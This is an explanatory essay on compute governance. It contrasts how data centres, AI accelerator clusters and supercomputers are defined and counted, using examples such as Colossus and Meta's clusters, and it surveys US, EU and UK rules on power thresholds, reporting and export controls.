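# Data Centres, Supercomputers and AI Accelerator Clusters in Compute Governance

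## Accelerators, clusters, supercomputers and data centres

A data centre is a building, part of a building or group of buildings that houses computers and supplies their power, cooling, network connections and security. A cluster is a set of computers joined by a fast network so that they can work together on one job. Developers train the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models in data centres, on clusters of AI accelerators, which are chips specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. Compute governance is the effort to oversee AI through this hardware, for instance by restricting chip sales or requiring the owners of large machines to report them. Any such rule has to count data centres, clusters, or the chips and the calculations they perform. These counts differ because one data centre can hold several clusters and one cluster can extend over several data centres.

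The Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, contains several clusters. SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, owns the chips. According to *Colossus 2*, an entry in the public database of the research group Epoch AI, a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia processors came online in late 2025 and a second of the same size by April 2026, and the company had added at least 220,000 more processors by June. SpaceXAI, the AI developer Anthropic and the programming software company Cursor all use the site. Epoch AI lists them as users of the whole site, without specifying which firm uses which cluster or whether a fast network connects the clusters.

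Meta, the owner of Facebook, has done the reverse, spreading single clusters across several buildings. In late 2023 it built two clusters of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each designed to use all the power available in one building. According to Meta (2025), the company then emptied five working data centres and built a single cluster of 129,000 H100s across them. It designed the next cluster, Prometheus, to span several of its ordinary buildings, some weatherproof tents and rented space in neighbouring data centres. Colossus 2 would appear at least twice in a count of clusters, while Meta's 129,000-chip machine would appear once. Meta's machine would appear five times in a count of buildings, and each machine would appear once in a count of sites.

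### From chip to campus

Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), mainly from Nvidia. Google makes its own kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU). An ordinary processor (CPU) is built to handle varied instructions, while an accelerator carries out many multiplications and additions at once. This suits neural networks because nearly all their computation is multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices).

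Accelerators are installed in servers, which are mounted in racks. *Compute at Scale*, Pilz and Heim's (2023) survey of the data centre industry, gives the example of Nvidia's standard server, which holds eight H100s, each rated at 700 watts, and has a power capacity of 10.2 kilowatts including its other components. In Meta's clusters of late 2023, two eight-GPU servers fill a rack. According to Lockwood's *Meta's H100 clusters*, 192 racks form a "pod" of 3,072 GPUs and eight pods form a cluster, for a total of 24,576 GPUs in 1,536 racks.

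Newer equipment is much denser. Meta's installation for Nvidia's Blackwell chips puts 72 GPUs into two racks that draw about 140 kilowatts. The company's older buildings have no liquid cooling, so it placed four racks of cooling equipment beside the GPU racks. Meta calls these six racks a pod, the same word Lockwood uses for 3,072 GPUs.

Even the number of chips can be ambiguous. Nvidia sells a "superchip", the GB200, which contains two B200 GPUs, and a rack-sized server, the GB200 NVL72, which contains 72 B200s. Epoch AI explains in its *Methodology* that, in its experience, an industry report of "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 B200s, though it could be read literally as 50,000 superchips, which would contain 100,000 GPUs.

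Nvidia's NVLink connects GPUs directly within a server and, in the newest designs, across a whole rack. Data travels between racks through switches, over InfiniBand (a network technology from scientific computing) or RoCE (a fast variant of Ethernet). Racks stand in data halls, one or more halls make up a building, and several buildings on one site form a campus. Meta typically puts five or more identical buildings on a site, each with power in the low tens of megawatts.

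### What makes machines a cluster

Training a large model takes a very long series of steps. In each step, every chip computes its share, and the chips exchange results before the next step can start. The speed of this exchange depends on the network's bandwidth, the amount of data it carries per second, and its latency, the delay before a message arrives. All the chips must wait for the slowest one. Meta found that a single lagging GPU held up a whole cluster and that a single failure could stop the job.

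*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji et al., 2025) describes the network that Meta built for jobs of this size. A first layer of switches connects the GPUs in a rack, a second connects the racks in what Meta calls an AI zone, and a third connects the zones in a building. A mesh of links joins the top layer in each building to those in all the others. The delay between racks in the same zone is 7 times the delay within a rack, rising to 15 times between zones and 30 times between buildings. The machines in a zone could send 2.8 times as much traffic as the links leading out of it can carry. Engineers call this ratio over-subscription, and it is the same between buildings. In the network Meta used for its earlier Llama 3 model, the ratio between zones was 7.

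Engineers arrange the work to fit these differences. Tensor parallelism splits a single matrix multiplication over several chips, which must exchange data constantly, so engineers keep it on the fastest links. Data parallelism trains several copies of the model, each on different data. The copies must combine their results, but much of that traffic can flow while the chips do other calculations. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a design that runs on the same Meta network and keeps each copy inside one zone or building, with different copies in different buildings.

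That paper also says that a cluster of over 100,000 GPUs "inevitably" spans several buildings. This is true of buildings like Meta's. The servers for 100,000 H100s, at 10.2 kilowatts for every eight, need about 128 megawatts, several times what one of Meta's ordinary buildings supplies. A building with a larger power supply could hold them all, so the number of buildings in a cluster depends on the builder's habits at least as much as on the technology.

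The hardware also has no natural boundary. Communication slows beyond the rack, again beyond the zone and again beyond the building, so anyone defining a cluster has to choose where it ends. Some legal definitions do this by setting a minimum bandwidth. Training runs that span distant sites add even slower links.

The machines also need scheduling software that can reserve all of them for one job and start them together. Si and colleagues write that Meta's largest jobs must be scheduled "across GPU clusters and even across data center buildings", where "cluster" evidently means something smaller than the whole machine. The definition requires that the machines be able to run one job together, whether or not they do. Meta's 4,000-GPU systems, for example, already counted as clusters around 2022, when a typical training job used 128 GPUs. A few weeks after the company turned to large language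 models, single jobs were using all 4,000.

Training a large AI model also requires a suitable network between the chips. Epoch AI notes that some owners build GPU clusters for purposes other than AI and leave out the network that the most demanding AI jobs require. Two clusters with the same number and type of chips can therefore differ in whether anyone could train a large model on them.

### What makes a place a data centre

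ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines a data centre in ISO/IEC 22237-1 as "a structure, or group of structures" for housing, interconnecting and running computing and telecommunications equipment in one central place. The definition also includes everything that distributes power and controls the environment, and the resilience and security needed for the desired level of service. The equipment has to store, process or transport data, but ISO sets no minimum size and doesn't require a particular kind of chip or machines that work together. A hall of H100s and a hall of e-mail servers are therefore both data centres. The choice of computing equipment is outside the scope of the whole series of standards.

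Two notes to the definition leave room for choice about what counts as one data centre. One allows a structure to consist of several buildings, and the other allows a data centre to occupy only part of a larger building. Meta's five emptied buildings can therefore count as one data centre or as five, which is how Meta counts them. ISO also uses "facility" more narrowly than people usually do, to mean the spaces and pathways for one particular system, such as the power supply. Most writers on AI policy use the word for the whole data centre.

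Pilz and Heim describe what the supporting equipment does. Power comes from the grid, through an on-site substation in large data centres. Batteries cover short outages, and diesel generators take over in longer ones. Cooling systems remove heat and keep most halls between 18 and 27°C. Fences, cameras, guards and biometric locks protect the hardware, and fibre links connect it to the internet. Supporting equipment uses 10 to 40 per cent of a typical data centre's power.

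The term "data centre" has no lower size limit, so people use it for a room with a dozen servers as well as for the largest campuses. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres with a capacity above 0.1 megawatts, but only 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts. Data centres above 10 megawatts could house a large supercomputer at the time, though few did.

Epoch AI, which tracks the largest sites, defines an AI data centre in *Data Centers* as one or more buildings that are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometres apart), have the same hardware owner or the same operator, and run chips specialised for AI. The buildings "may or may not be networked together", whereas a cluster is defined by its network. ISO's definition of a data centre doesn't include ownership or distance.

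### Terms and their blurring

Pilz and Heim proposed a vocabulary to distinguish these terms. In their scheme, a data centre consists of computer hardware and the infrastructure that supports it. A compute cluster is a group of hardware in a data centre linked by high-bandwidth connections, and one data centre may host several. A supercomputer is a large cluster built to work as a unified system on demanding tasks. An AI compute cluster has many accelerators and especially fast connections, and the largest of these, capable of training a model like GPT-4, are AI supercomputers.

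They offered these definitions tentatively, warning that the industry has few standard ones and that companies use many of the terms loosely for marketing. Their categories have no sharp boundaries, and they thought it reasonably likely that they would change their minds about one or more terms. They also state that their survey uses "data center" for hardware clusters of various sizes. Their scheme places a cluster *in* a data centre, which fits Meta's two machines of 2023 but fits the later 129,000-GPU machine only if the five buildings count as one data centre.

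Two years later, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) gave the last of these terms a numerical definition in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They define an AI supercomputer as a system on one contiguous campus that can support the training of large AI models, contains AI chips and reaches at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading system of its time. The single-campus requirement is a co-location condition, meaning that machines count as one cluster only if they are in one place. Because the 1 per cent threshold rises with the performance of the leading system, a new machine could miss it with hardware that would have qualified a few years before.

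The dataset from this work shows how loosely people use these terms. *AI Supercomputers*, the dataset's public page by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, notes that people also call such systems "GPU clusters" or "AI datacenters". Epoch AI later renamed the dataset "GPU clusters" to reflect its broad coverage, and has since retired it in favour of its database of data centres. Companies also mix the terms. Meta (2024) used the phrase "data center scale cluster" when announcing its 24,576-GPU machines.

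Engineers had good reason to treat the building and the machine as one. In *The Datacenter as a Computer* (2009), the Google engineers Luiz André Barroso and Urs Hölzle argued that the thousands of servers behind a service such as web search should be designed and programmed as a single machine, which they called a warehouse-scale computer. It has one owner, largely uniform hardware and common management software, whereas a traditional data centre runs many unrelated programs on separate equipment in the same building. Where those conditions hold, counting buildings gives roughly the same result as counting computers. The counts differ when several tenants keep separate computers in one building, or when a single computer spans several buildings.

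### Owners, operators and users

Up to four parties can be involved with one chip: the owner of the building, the owner of the hardware, the cloud operator that rents out access to it, and the user who runs the job. Pilz and Heim distinguish four common arrangements. A company may run its own hardware in its own building for its own purposes. It may put its hardware in a specialised landlord's building, which the industry calls colocation (unrelated to the co-location condition above). A cloud company may rent out computing from its own building, or from space it leases from a landlord. In the last case the landlord, the cloud company and the customer are three separate firms, and the customer usually does not know where the machines are.

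Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the chips at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and OpenAI as their user. It adds that the owner of the chips need not own or operate the building. SpaceX built Colossus 1, the older of the two Memphis sites, for its own models. In May 2026 Anthropic announced an agreement to use all of the site's capacity, which Epoch AI records as over 220,000 GPUs, but SpaceX still owned it. According to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity across both Memphis sites, and either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google and to the startup Reflection AI, according to The Next Web (2026). A register of buildings or hardware owners would not have shown that Colossus 1 had a new user that May.

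The user is also the hardest of these parties to identify from outside. Epoch AI names a chip owner for 86 of its 96 sites and a user for 71, but marks some of these names as only likely or speculative. Even a known user may have only part of the site, because one data centre can run many jobs at once or be divided among customers (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*). In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose placing legal duties on "compute providers", the firms that make computing available for AI, and give the legal entity priority over the physical location. They prefer "compute provider" to "cloud" because it also covers a company like Meta, which supplies computing mainly to itself.

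### Measures of computing and power

FLOP/s and FLOP look alike and measure different things. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of arithmetic operations a machine can perform in a second. FLOP is a total, the number of operations a training run has used. The two are related by

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds,

where utilisation is the fraction of the peak rate that the chips actually achieve. Pilz and colleagues rate Colossus 1, as it stood in March 2025 with 200,000 chips, at 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. In a day at full utilisation it would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and in practice less. The total for a given training run stays about the same whatever machine performs it, and only the time changes. The original run for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took two weeks, and the same run on Colossus would take under two hours.

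A rate means little without its precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less exact but faster to multiply. The figure for Colossus is for 16-bit numbers and works out at 1.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip. For 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI puts the H100 at 1.979 × 10¹⁵, about twice as much. Nvidia's data sheet lists double that 8-bit rate, but with "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some of the numbers. Epoch AI halves Nvidia's figure because most training does not use that mode. Public statements can easily include such doublings. Meta rates its 72-GPU Blackwell installation at 360 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits, or 5 × 10¹⁵ per chip. Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 2 imply about the same rate per Blackwell chip at 8 bits without sparsity. The 16-bit rate should be about half that, so Meta's figure probably includes sparsity.

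Epoch AI compares sites with different chips by dividing each site's total 8-bit computing rate by that of one H100, and calls the result H100-equivalents. The first 110,000 processors at Colossus 2 come to 278,000 H100-equivalents.

Power figures also differ in what they include. IT power is what the computers, network and storage use, and facility power adds cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI puts the 96 sites it follows at 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of facility power. Companies sometimes publish a third figure. SpaceX's filing lists the first Colossus 2 cluster at 210 megawatts of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean the GPU servers alone. Epoch AI estimates that the rest of the computing equipment brings IT power to 239 megawatts. Adding its default 40 per cent allowance for cooling and other overheads at a site of this kind gives a facility power of about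 335 megawatts.

### Scientific and AI supercomputers

The term "supercomputer" is older than "AI cluster" and comes from science. Government laboratories and universities built supercomputers to simulate weather, materials or nuclear weapons, and a single machine typically serves many research groups with very different programs. These simulations often need 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. The standard test, LINPACK, therefore measures how fast a machine solves a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, and the Top500 list ranks the world's supercomputers by the result.

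Neural networks tolerate much lower numerical precision. Pilz and colleagues record that AI training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit arithmetic between 2019 and early 2025, and Epoch AI now believes that most frontier training runs use 8 bits. An AI training cluster therefore consists of chips with fast memory and strong matrix units for low-precision arithmetic, connected by a network designed for thousands of chips working in step. The owners of such clusters seldom run LINPACK. El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, headed the Top500 list in 2025, but in May of that year it had less than a quarter of Colossus's performance by the measures that matter for AI.

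The categories still overlap. Pilz and colleagues count both El Capitan and Summit as AI supercomputers in their dataset. Summit, at the Oak Ridge laboratory, led the dataset in 2019 with 27,648 Nvidia GPUs. They caution that the large machines of those early years were used mainly for scientific research and may not be directly comparable with later ones. Pilz and Heim note that AI clusters and general-purpose clusters occupy similar data centres and use comparable servers, and that an outside observer who does not know which chips are inside may be unable to tell which kind a building holds.

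## The case for counting facilities

A large data centre is hard to hide, though an outside observer may not know which chips it holds. It takes up land, draws heavily on the local grid, must shed its heat and usually needs several permits. Energy regulators, planning authorities and the agencies that protect critical infrastructure therefore count sites. So do people who live nearby, and politicians who want to stop the construction of AI data centres. The effects that concern them are local, and the site stays in place while owners replace the chips, rewire the network and change tenants.

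### Visibility, permits and time

Epoch AI compiles its database of the largest sites from satellite images, permits and public statements. Analysts can estimate how much power a site will need if an image shows a new roof, rows of cooling equipment or a substation, but they can't see from the image how the chips inside are connected.

Governments have better access because builders must apply to them for approval, and officials can demand information before granting it. President Trump's Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (July 2025), illustrates how many approvals a site can involve. It directs agencies to speed up construction by easing rules under the federal laws on clean air, clean water, toxic substances and contaminated land, reviewing effects on endangered species for many projects at once, and offering federal land.

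Electricity adds to this leverage. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) describes power as the biggest obstacle to getting AI infrastructure running. A developer who wants hundreds of megawatts from the grid has to tell the utility how much, where and when.

Large sites also take time to build. In January 2025, President Biden's Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, aimed to have AI data centres on federal land fully permitted by the end of that year and running by the end of 2027. Even a government trying to build quickly allowed two years between the two deadlines, which is long enough for a regulator to act.

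The contents of a site can change much faster. SpaceXAI roughly doubled the number of processors at Colossus 2 between April and June 2026, so an annual register could have been badly out of date within weeks. Meta's use of tents for part of its Prometheus cluster suggests that buildings can go up quickly too. The delay comes mostly from the power supply, so a register that records each site's contracted megawatts will stay accurate for longer than one that records its equipment.

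Physical security also applies to the whole site, since fences, guards and locks protect everything in a building, whatever its computers are running. Biden's order defined "lab-security measures" as steps against threats to a data centre's operation or the information inside it. A few months earlier, the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had asked operators in its *Request For Comments on Bolstering Data Center Growth, Resilience, and Security* (2024) whether they took special physical precautions where they trained or ran the most advanced models. Securing one site is not enough when a company keeps copies of a model in several places, because a thief needs only the least protected one.

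### The two executive orders

Biden's order defined three terms, each narrower than the last. A "data center" is a facility for storing, managing, processing and disseminating electronic information for a computer network. It can be one or more structures or "a dedicated space within such structure", so a rented hall can count as a data centre. An "AI data center" is a data centre "used primarily with respect to developing or operating AI". A "frontier AI data center" is an AI data centre that can produce, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matches or surpasses the best of its day.

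A planning officer could determine whether a building is a "data center" or an "AI data center" by visiting it and checking the owner's accounts. Whether it is a "frontier AI data center" depends on what the machines can do together, which is a property of a cluster. That term is also circular, because its standard changes with the best current model.

The order's site criteria, however, dealt almost entirely with land. The Defense and Energy departments each had to find at least three federal sites for frontier AI data centres, if possible by 28 February 2025. They were to prefer sites with suitable terrain, clean air and spare capacity on nearby high-voltage lines, away from protected waters, and to limit harm to local people's health and access to resources. None of the criteria concerned the chips or the network between them.

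Trump's order revoked Biden's on 23 July 2025 and replaced its test of capability with a test of electricity demand. The new definition, which has applied since, describes a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts "of new load dedicated to AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation". Inference means running a finished model, and synthetic data is computer-generated training material.

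Because the load must be new, an existing site of any size is outside the definition unless it grows by more than 100 megawatts. The load must also be dedicated to the listed uses, so a 150-megawatt campus with 80 megawatts for AI and the rest for e-mail and storage doesn't qualify. It is unclear whether "AI" also modifies "simulation". If it doesn't, a large enough new supercomputer for weather forecasting would qualify.

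The order reserves its financial support and faster reviews for "Qualifying Projects". A project can qualify by adding more than 100 megawatts of load, and the order counts a facility as a data centre project only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new load. Every data centre project therefore qualifies automatically, and electrical load is the only numerical criterion it has to meet. A project can also qualify if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it protects national security, or if one of four cabinet secretaries designates it, but these routes matter only for related projects such as transmission lines and chip factories.

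### Reporting and resilience in Europe

The European Union's threshold is far lower because it serves a different purpose. Article 12 of the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to publish information on each one every year, including its floor area, energy and water use, reuse of waste heat and share of renewable energy. Data centres used only for defence or civil protection are exempt. The duty applies both to an AI training site and to a data centre that stores a bank's records, and operators don't have to report whether the machines form a cluster.

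The EU threshold counts IT power, whereas American bills mostly count peak demand, which includes cooling. Epoch AI estimates that the largest sites use about 1.3 times as much power in total as their IT equipment does. At that ratio, a 100-megawatt American threshold corresponds to about 77 megawatts of IT power, which is still about 150 times the European figure. A government needs reports from thousands of ordinary data centres to compile statistics on energy efficiency, but it can ignore most of them if it only wants to protect the grid from sudden new demand.

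Britain's concern is with interruptions, so the number of people who depend on a data centre matters more than the type of chip in it. In September 2024 the government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside water and energy. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would oblige operators to manage security risks and report serious incidents. The threshold is 1 megawatt of rated IT load for a data centre that serves other organisations, and 10 megawatts for one that an organisation runs only for itself. The operators of two identical 5-megawatt halls could therefore have different duties, because a failure at a hall that serves other organisations would cut off many customers, while a failure at one used only by its owner would mainly hurt the owner.

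### Who pays for the grid

Most American data-centre legislation in 2026 is about electricity bills. When a utility builds a power line or substation for a data centre, it may spread the cost over all its customers. If the data centre then closes or never opens, the other customers have to cover the cost.

The Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340, would address this by having state regulators consider a standard for utilities. Under the version in the House committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), utilities would set rates that recover from each "large-load customer" the full cost of the upgrades it makes necessary, even if it later stops buying power. They would also take financial guarantees before starting work. Regulators would have one year to begin considering the standard and two years to decide on it, but they could decline to adopt it.

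The committee's text defines a large-load customer as a non-residential customer seeking power for one or more facilities that need it "primarily to operate information technology infrastructure" and together have a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts "at a single site or campus". Five 25-megawatt buildings on one campus would count together if one company bought the power. If two companies on the same campus each signed a contract for 60 megawatts, neither would appear to be a large-load customer, although the grid would have to supply 120 megawatts there.

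An earlier version of the bill covered any project with a peak demand of 100 megawatts, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*. Manufacturers protested that this would include other energy-intensive industries, as Argus Media reported, while the data centre industry's trade group supported the bill. After the committee narrowed the text to data centres, the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, objected in *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) that any consumer of 100 megawatts or more should pay for the upgrades it needs.

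The centre is right about the grid, since a steelworks and a data centre that each need a new substation impose the same kind of cost. The argument for singling out data centres is practical, because they are the source of the recent growth and of the public anger. One amendment to a New Jersey bill changed "large load data centers" to "large load customers", and a later one changed it back. Senator Cynthia Lummis's POWER Up Act, which would set federal rules for connecting large users to interstate power lines, uses the broader category. According to S&P Global, the bill defines a "large-load facility" as any facility with a projected peak demand of 100 megawatts or more, and would leave siting and permits to the states and local authorities.

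The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act 417 to 3 on 16 September 2026, but Senate Democrats later blocked it in a 57-to-43 vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

A larger law has overtaken it. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) passed the Senate on 19 November and the House on 1 December, and Trump signed it two days later, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). Most of the act concerns faster permits for power lines, pipelines and power plants. It also directs federal regulators to make large data centres cover their electricity costs and the grid upgrades they need. Utilities must separately report the electricity they sell to data centres, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*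 (Edwards, 2026).

The consultancy Grid Strategies estimated in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) that the new transmission charges would raise $55 billion, $35 billion more than data centres might pay under existing policy. Edwards says the estimate covers the next decade. Utilities are to use the extra money to lower other customers' transmission charges.

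Congress may already be about to narrow the law. On 3 December the Senate passed S. 5848, which would exempt data centres that mainly provide internet or cable access, telecommunications or related services. According to *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026), the House will probably vote on the bill on 8 December and would need a two-thirds majority to pass it. Johnson's blog opposes the bill and quotes an analysis by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that also opposes it. Earthjustice considers the effect uncertain but thinks the exemption could extend to all cloud services and to companies that run AI models for customers.

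If Earthjustice is right, the owners of two sites with identical demand could pay different charges because one site trains models and the other answers users' questions. An owner might escape the charge by changing what the machines do. Such an exemption would undo much of the advantage of counting facilities, because regulators would have to find out what happens inside each one.

MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, compared ratepayer measures and found thresholds ranging from 10 megawatts in South Dakota to 150 in Alabama. It puts the average data centre at 5 to 10 megawatts. Maryland is setting up a data centre registry, but a count of buildings alone would be of little use there. The Daily Record (2026) reports that Virginia has 609 data centres and Maryland 53, yet electricity costs about 16 cents per kilowatt-hour in Virginia and 20 cents in Maryland. State Senator Katie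 Fry Hester, who wrote the data centre provisions, told the newspaper that the registry should give utilities and grid operators a more accurate picture of future demand. For that, they need the megawatts and location of each project far more than the total number of data centres.

### Environmental reports and moratoriums

Residents object to more than the price of electricity, and Edwards lists water consumption and noise among their reasons. Local opposition made data centres an issue in races and ballot measures across the country in the November 2026 midterms.

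Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced a reporting bill in the House on 8 June 2026, and Senator Ed Markey introduced its companion, the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026), in the Senate the next day. The Act would require the operator of every "artificial intelligence data center" to report annually to the Environmental Protection Agency. The term means a facility, or a group of facilities on one site or on connected sites, with a power capacity or peak load above 50 megawatts and infrastructure for training or running AI at scale.

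The reports would cover electricity from the grid and from on-site generators, water, air pollution, electronic waste, noise and light. Most of these can be measured at the site boundary. Two of the required figures, performance per watt and carbon intensity per task, also depend on the computing done inside. A 2024 version of the bill proposed only voluntary reports, with no threshold or penalties. Both 2026 bills are still in committee and will lapse if this Congress does not pass them before it ends in early January. Broadband Breakfast expects mandatory reporting to be under serious discussion in the next House, which Democrats will control. A separate proposal in the U.S. Congress, the Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act, would require reports to the states on each data centre of 25 megawatts or more, whether or not it is used for AI.

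Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* on 25 March 2026, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress had passed laws on the safety of AI products, workers' share of the gains and the effects of data centres. Communities would also need the power to reject projects before the ban could end. The campaign group Food & Water Watch worked closely on the bill with Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and it dismissed the Ratepayer Protection Act as inadequate, according to E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*.

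Sanders's bill has the most elaborate definition. The buildings and equipment must be on one site or on connected sites, be under common ownership or operation, and meet at least one of two further tests. The first is use for developing or operating AI models "at scale", with no minimum power. The second doesn't mention AI and covers sites above 20 megawatts that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or use liquid cooling.

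The rack figure suits 2023 hardware. The servers in one of Meta's H100 racks have a combined power capacity of 20.4 kilowatts, and the company's Blackwell racks draw about 70 kilowatts each. An inspector could check the power supply or the cooling without learning what the computers were doing. But the test also covers a liquid-cooled scientific supercomputer above 20 megawatts, even if it never trains a neural network.

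These definitions can classify the same site differently. Suppose a company opens a 120-megawatt campus, buys all the power under a single contract, and uses 40 megawatts for AI and 80 for ordinary cloud services. The campus would be a large-load customer under the committee's text of the Ratepayer Protection Act. It would also have to report under the Beyer-Barragán bill and would fall under Sanders's moratorium, because both count the power of the whole site once AI runs there at scale. It would not be an "AI data center" under Biden's revoked order, because AI is not its primary use, or a data center project under Trump's order, because its AI load is below 100 megawatts. A national total of AI data centres would include or omit the campus depending on the definition used.

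### Where one facility ends

Any threshold in megawatts needs a rule about which buildings to add together. Without one, a developer facing a 50-megawatt threshold could put up two 45-megawatt buildings on neighbouring plots and claim that neither reached the threshold.

The New Jersey bill counts the load at a single meter, or at a single contiguous facility if it has more than one meter. This matches the engineering, since the utility has to deliver the power to that site. The Beyer-Barragán and Sanders bills both extend to sites that are "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected". Neither defines "connected", which could refer to a private road, a shared power line or a fibre cable. If any fibre cable sufficed, the internet would join nearly all data centres into one, so a court would have to find a narrower meaning.

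A bill in the North Carolina General Assembly goes furthest, treating facilities as one data centre if they have a common owner or are "operationally or contractually integrated", even if they stand on separate parcels of land. A data centre is large if it has a projected peak demand of at least 40 megawatts or uses more than a billion litres of water a year. This definition prevents a company from staying under the thresholds by splitting a site across neighbouring plots. But read literally, it also combines one company's two 20-megawatt halls at opposite ends of the state, although they draw on different substations and probably different rivers. Operational integration could also include distant buildings that train one model together, in which case the state would be counting something close to a cluster.

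Markey's discussion draft, *Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts*, would require a federal certificate before a data centre is built. It sets a threshold of 50 megawatts and leaves the Federal Communications Commission to add other criteria, including rules against circumvention. The agency could then respond to evasive designs as they appeared, but developers would be less certain which projects need a certificate.

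### The objection from joint capability

Critics of facility counting object that regulators can't tell from a site's size what its machines can do together. A 200-megawatt campus might contain one cluster able to train a leading model, or twenty unconnected clusters owned by twenty firms. The permit and the electricity meter readings would look the same in either case, and converting megawatts into computing capacity is also difficult.

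Not knowing how a facility's chips are connected does little harm when the concern is the grid, water or land use. A 200-megawatt campus needs the same power lines either way, makes the same noise and, with the same cooling system, uses the same amount of water. Requiring the owner to prove how the chips are connected would add cost and disputes over secrecy without changing the decision. It could even make the rule worse, since an owner might avoid a grid charge by dividing the internal network while drawing just as much power.

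One technical exception is that chips in a training cluster work in step, so they also pause in step. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that tens of thousands of GPUs could raise or lower their power use at the same moment, for example while waiting for a copy of the model to be saved, which changed the data centre's power demand by tens of megawatts. Twenty unrelated clusters would rarely do this together. A grid operator therefore has some reason to care whether chips are working jointly, but it can measure and limit the swings at the connection point without inspecting the network.

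The reply is much weaker for a rule meant to address the dangers of AI itself. Sanders's bill opens with warnings from AI researchers and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Yet its moratorium would leave existing data centres running, with no limit on the models developers train there. The quarterly reports the bill would require on each site would cover water, noise, wages and subsidies, but not the number of chips or the computing they perform. The bill goes beyond the site only in its export controls, which would ban shipments of computing hardware to countries without comparable laws if the hardware is for an AI data centre, or for training or deploying AI models at scale anywhere else.

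## The case for counting clusters

The site reports in Sanders's bill would leave out the chips and the network between them, which determine what a developer can train at the site. One H100 alone, at its full 16-bit rate, would take more than 3,000 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of training run that the United States first chose to track in 2023. A hall full of H100s with no fast network between them is little better, because the chips must exchange results at every step of training. Supporters of counting clusters conclude that a government worried about what developers may soon train should find out who has machines capable of that training, where the machines are and how powerful they are.

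The list would be short. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its proposed thresholds for models and clusters (Federal Register, 2024). By contrast, Pilz and Heim estimated that there were at least 10,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts. A developer also needs a cluster before it can train a model, so officials who know about the cluster can ask questions before the model exists.

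The hard part of counting clusters is defining them. Five texts drafted since 2022 set thresholds ranging from 16 to about 100,000 chips, and they differ on whether the machines must share a building, how fast the network must be and which arithmetic to count. An older set of rules, which counted single computers, shows why the newer texts count clusters instead.

### Export controls on single computers

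During the Cold War and for years afterwards, the United States and its allies restricted sales of fast computers, which weapons designers used to simulate nuclear explosions and missile flight. From 1991 they rated each computer by its Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The formula multiplied a processor's speed by a factor for the length of its numbers:

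L = 1/3 + (bits per number) / 96.

The factor was 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers, so calculations with shorter numbers counted for less. The exporter then added up the processors in the machine, usually giving less weight to those after the first.

From 1996 an American company needed a licence to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer, or above 7,000 to a civilian one, in about 50 countries that included China, Russia and India. Ordinary processors soon approached those speeds, and the government kept raising the limit, which reached 190,000 MTOPS in 2002.

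Clusters were a bigger problem for export controls than faster processors. In 1994 researchers at NASA built Beowulf, which joined 16 ordinary PC processors by Ethernet and divided a single scientific program among them. Each PC was far below the export limits, and under the CTP rules exporters were not to add together computers joined by a local area network. A foreign weapons laboratory could therefore buy many small computers without a licence and connect them itself. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, concluded in December 2000 that the controls were ineffective because they applied to individual machines. In 2003 Virginia Tech, an American university, built the third-fastest supercomputer in the world from 1,100 Apple desktop computers.

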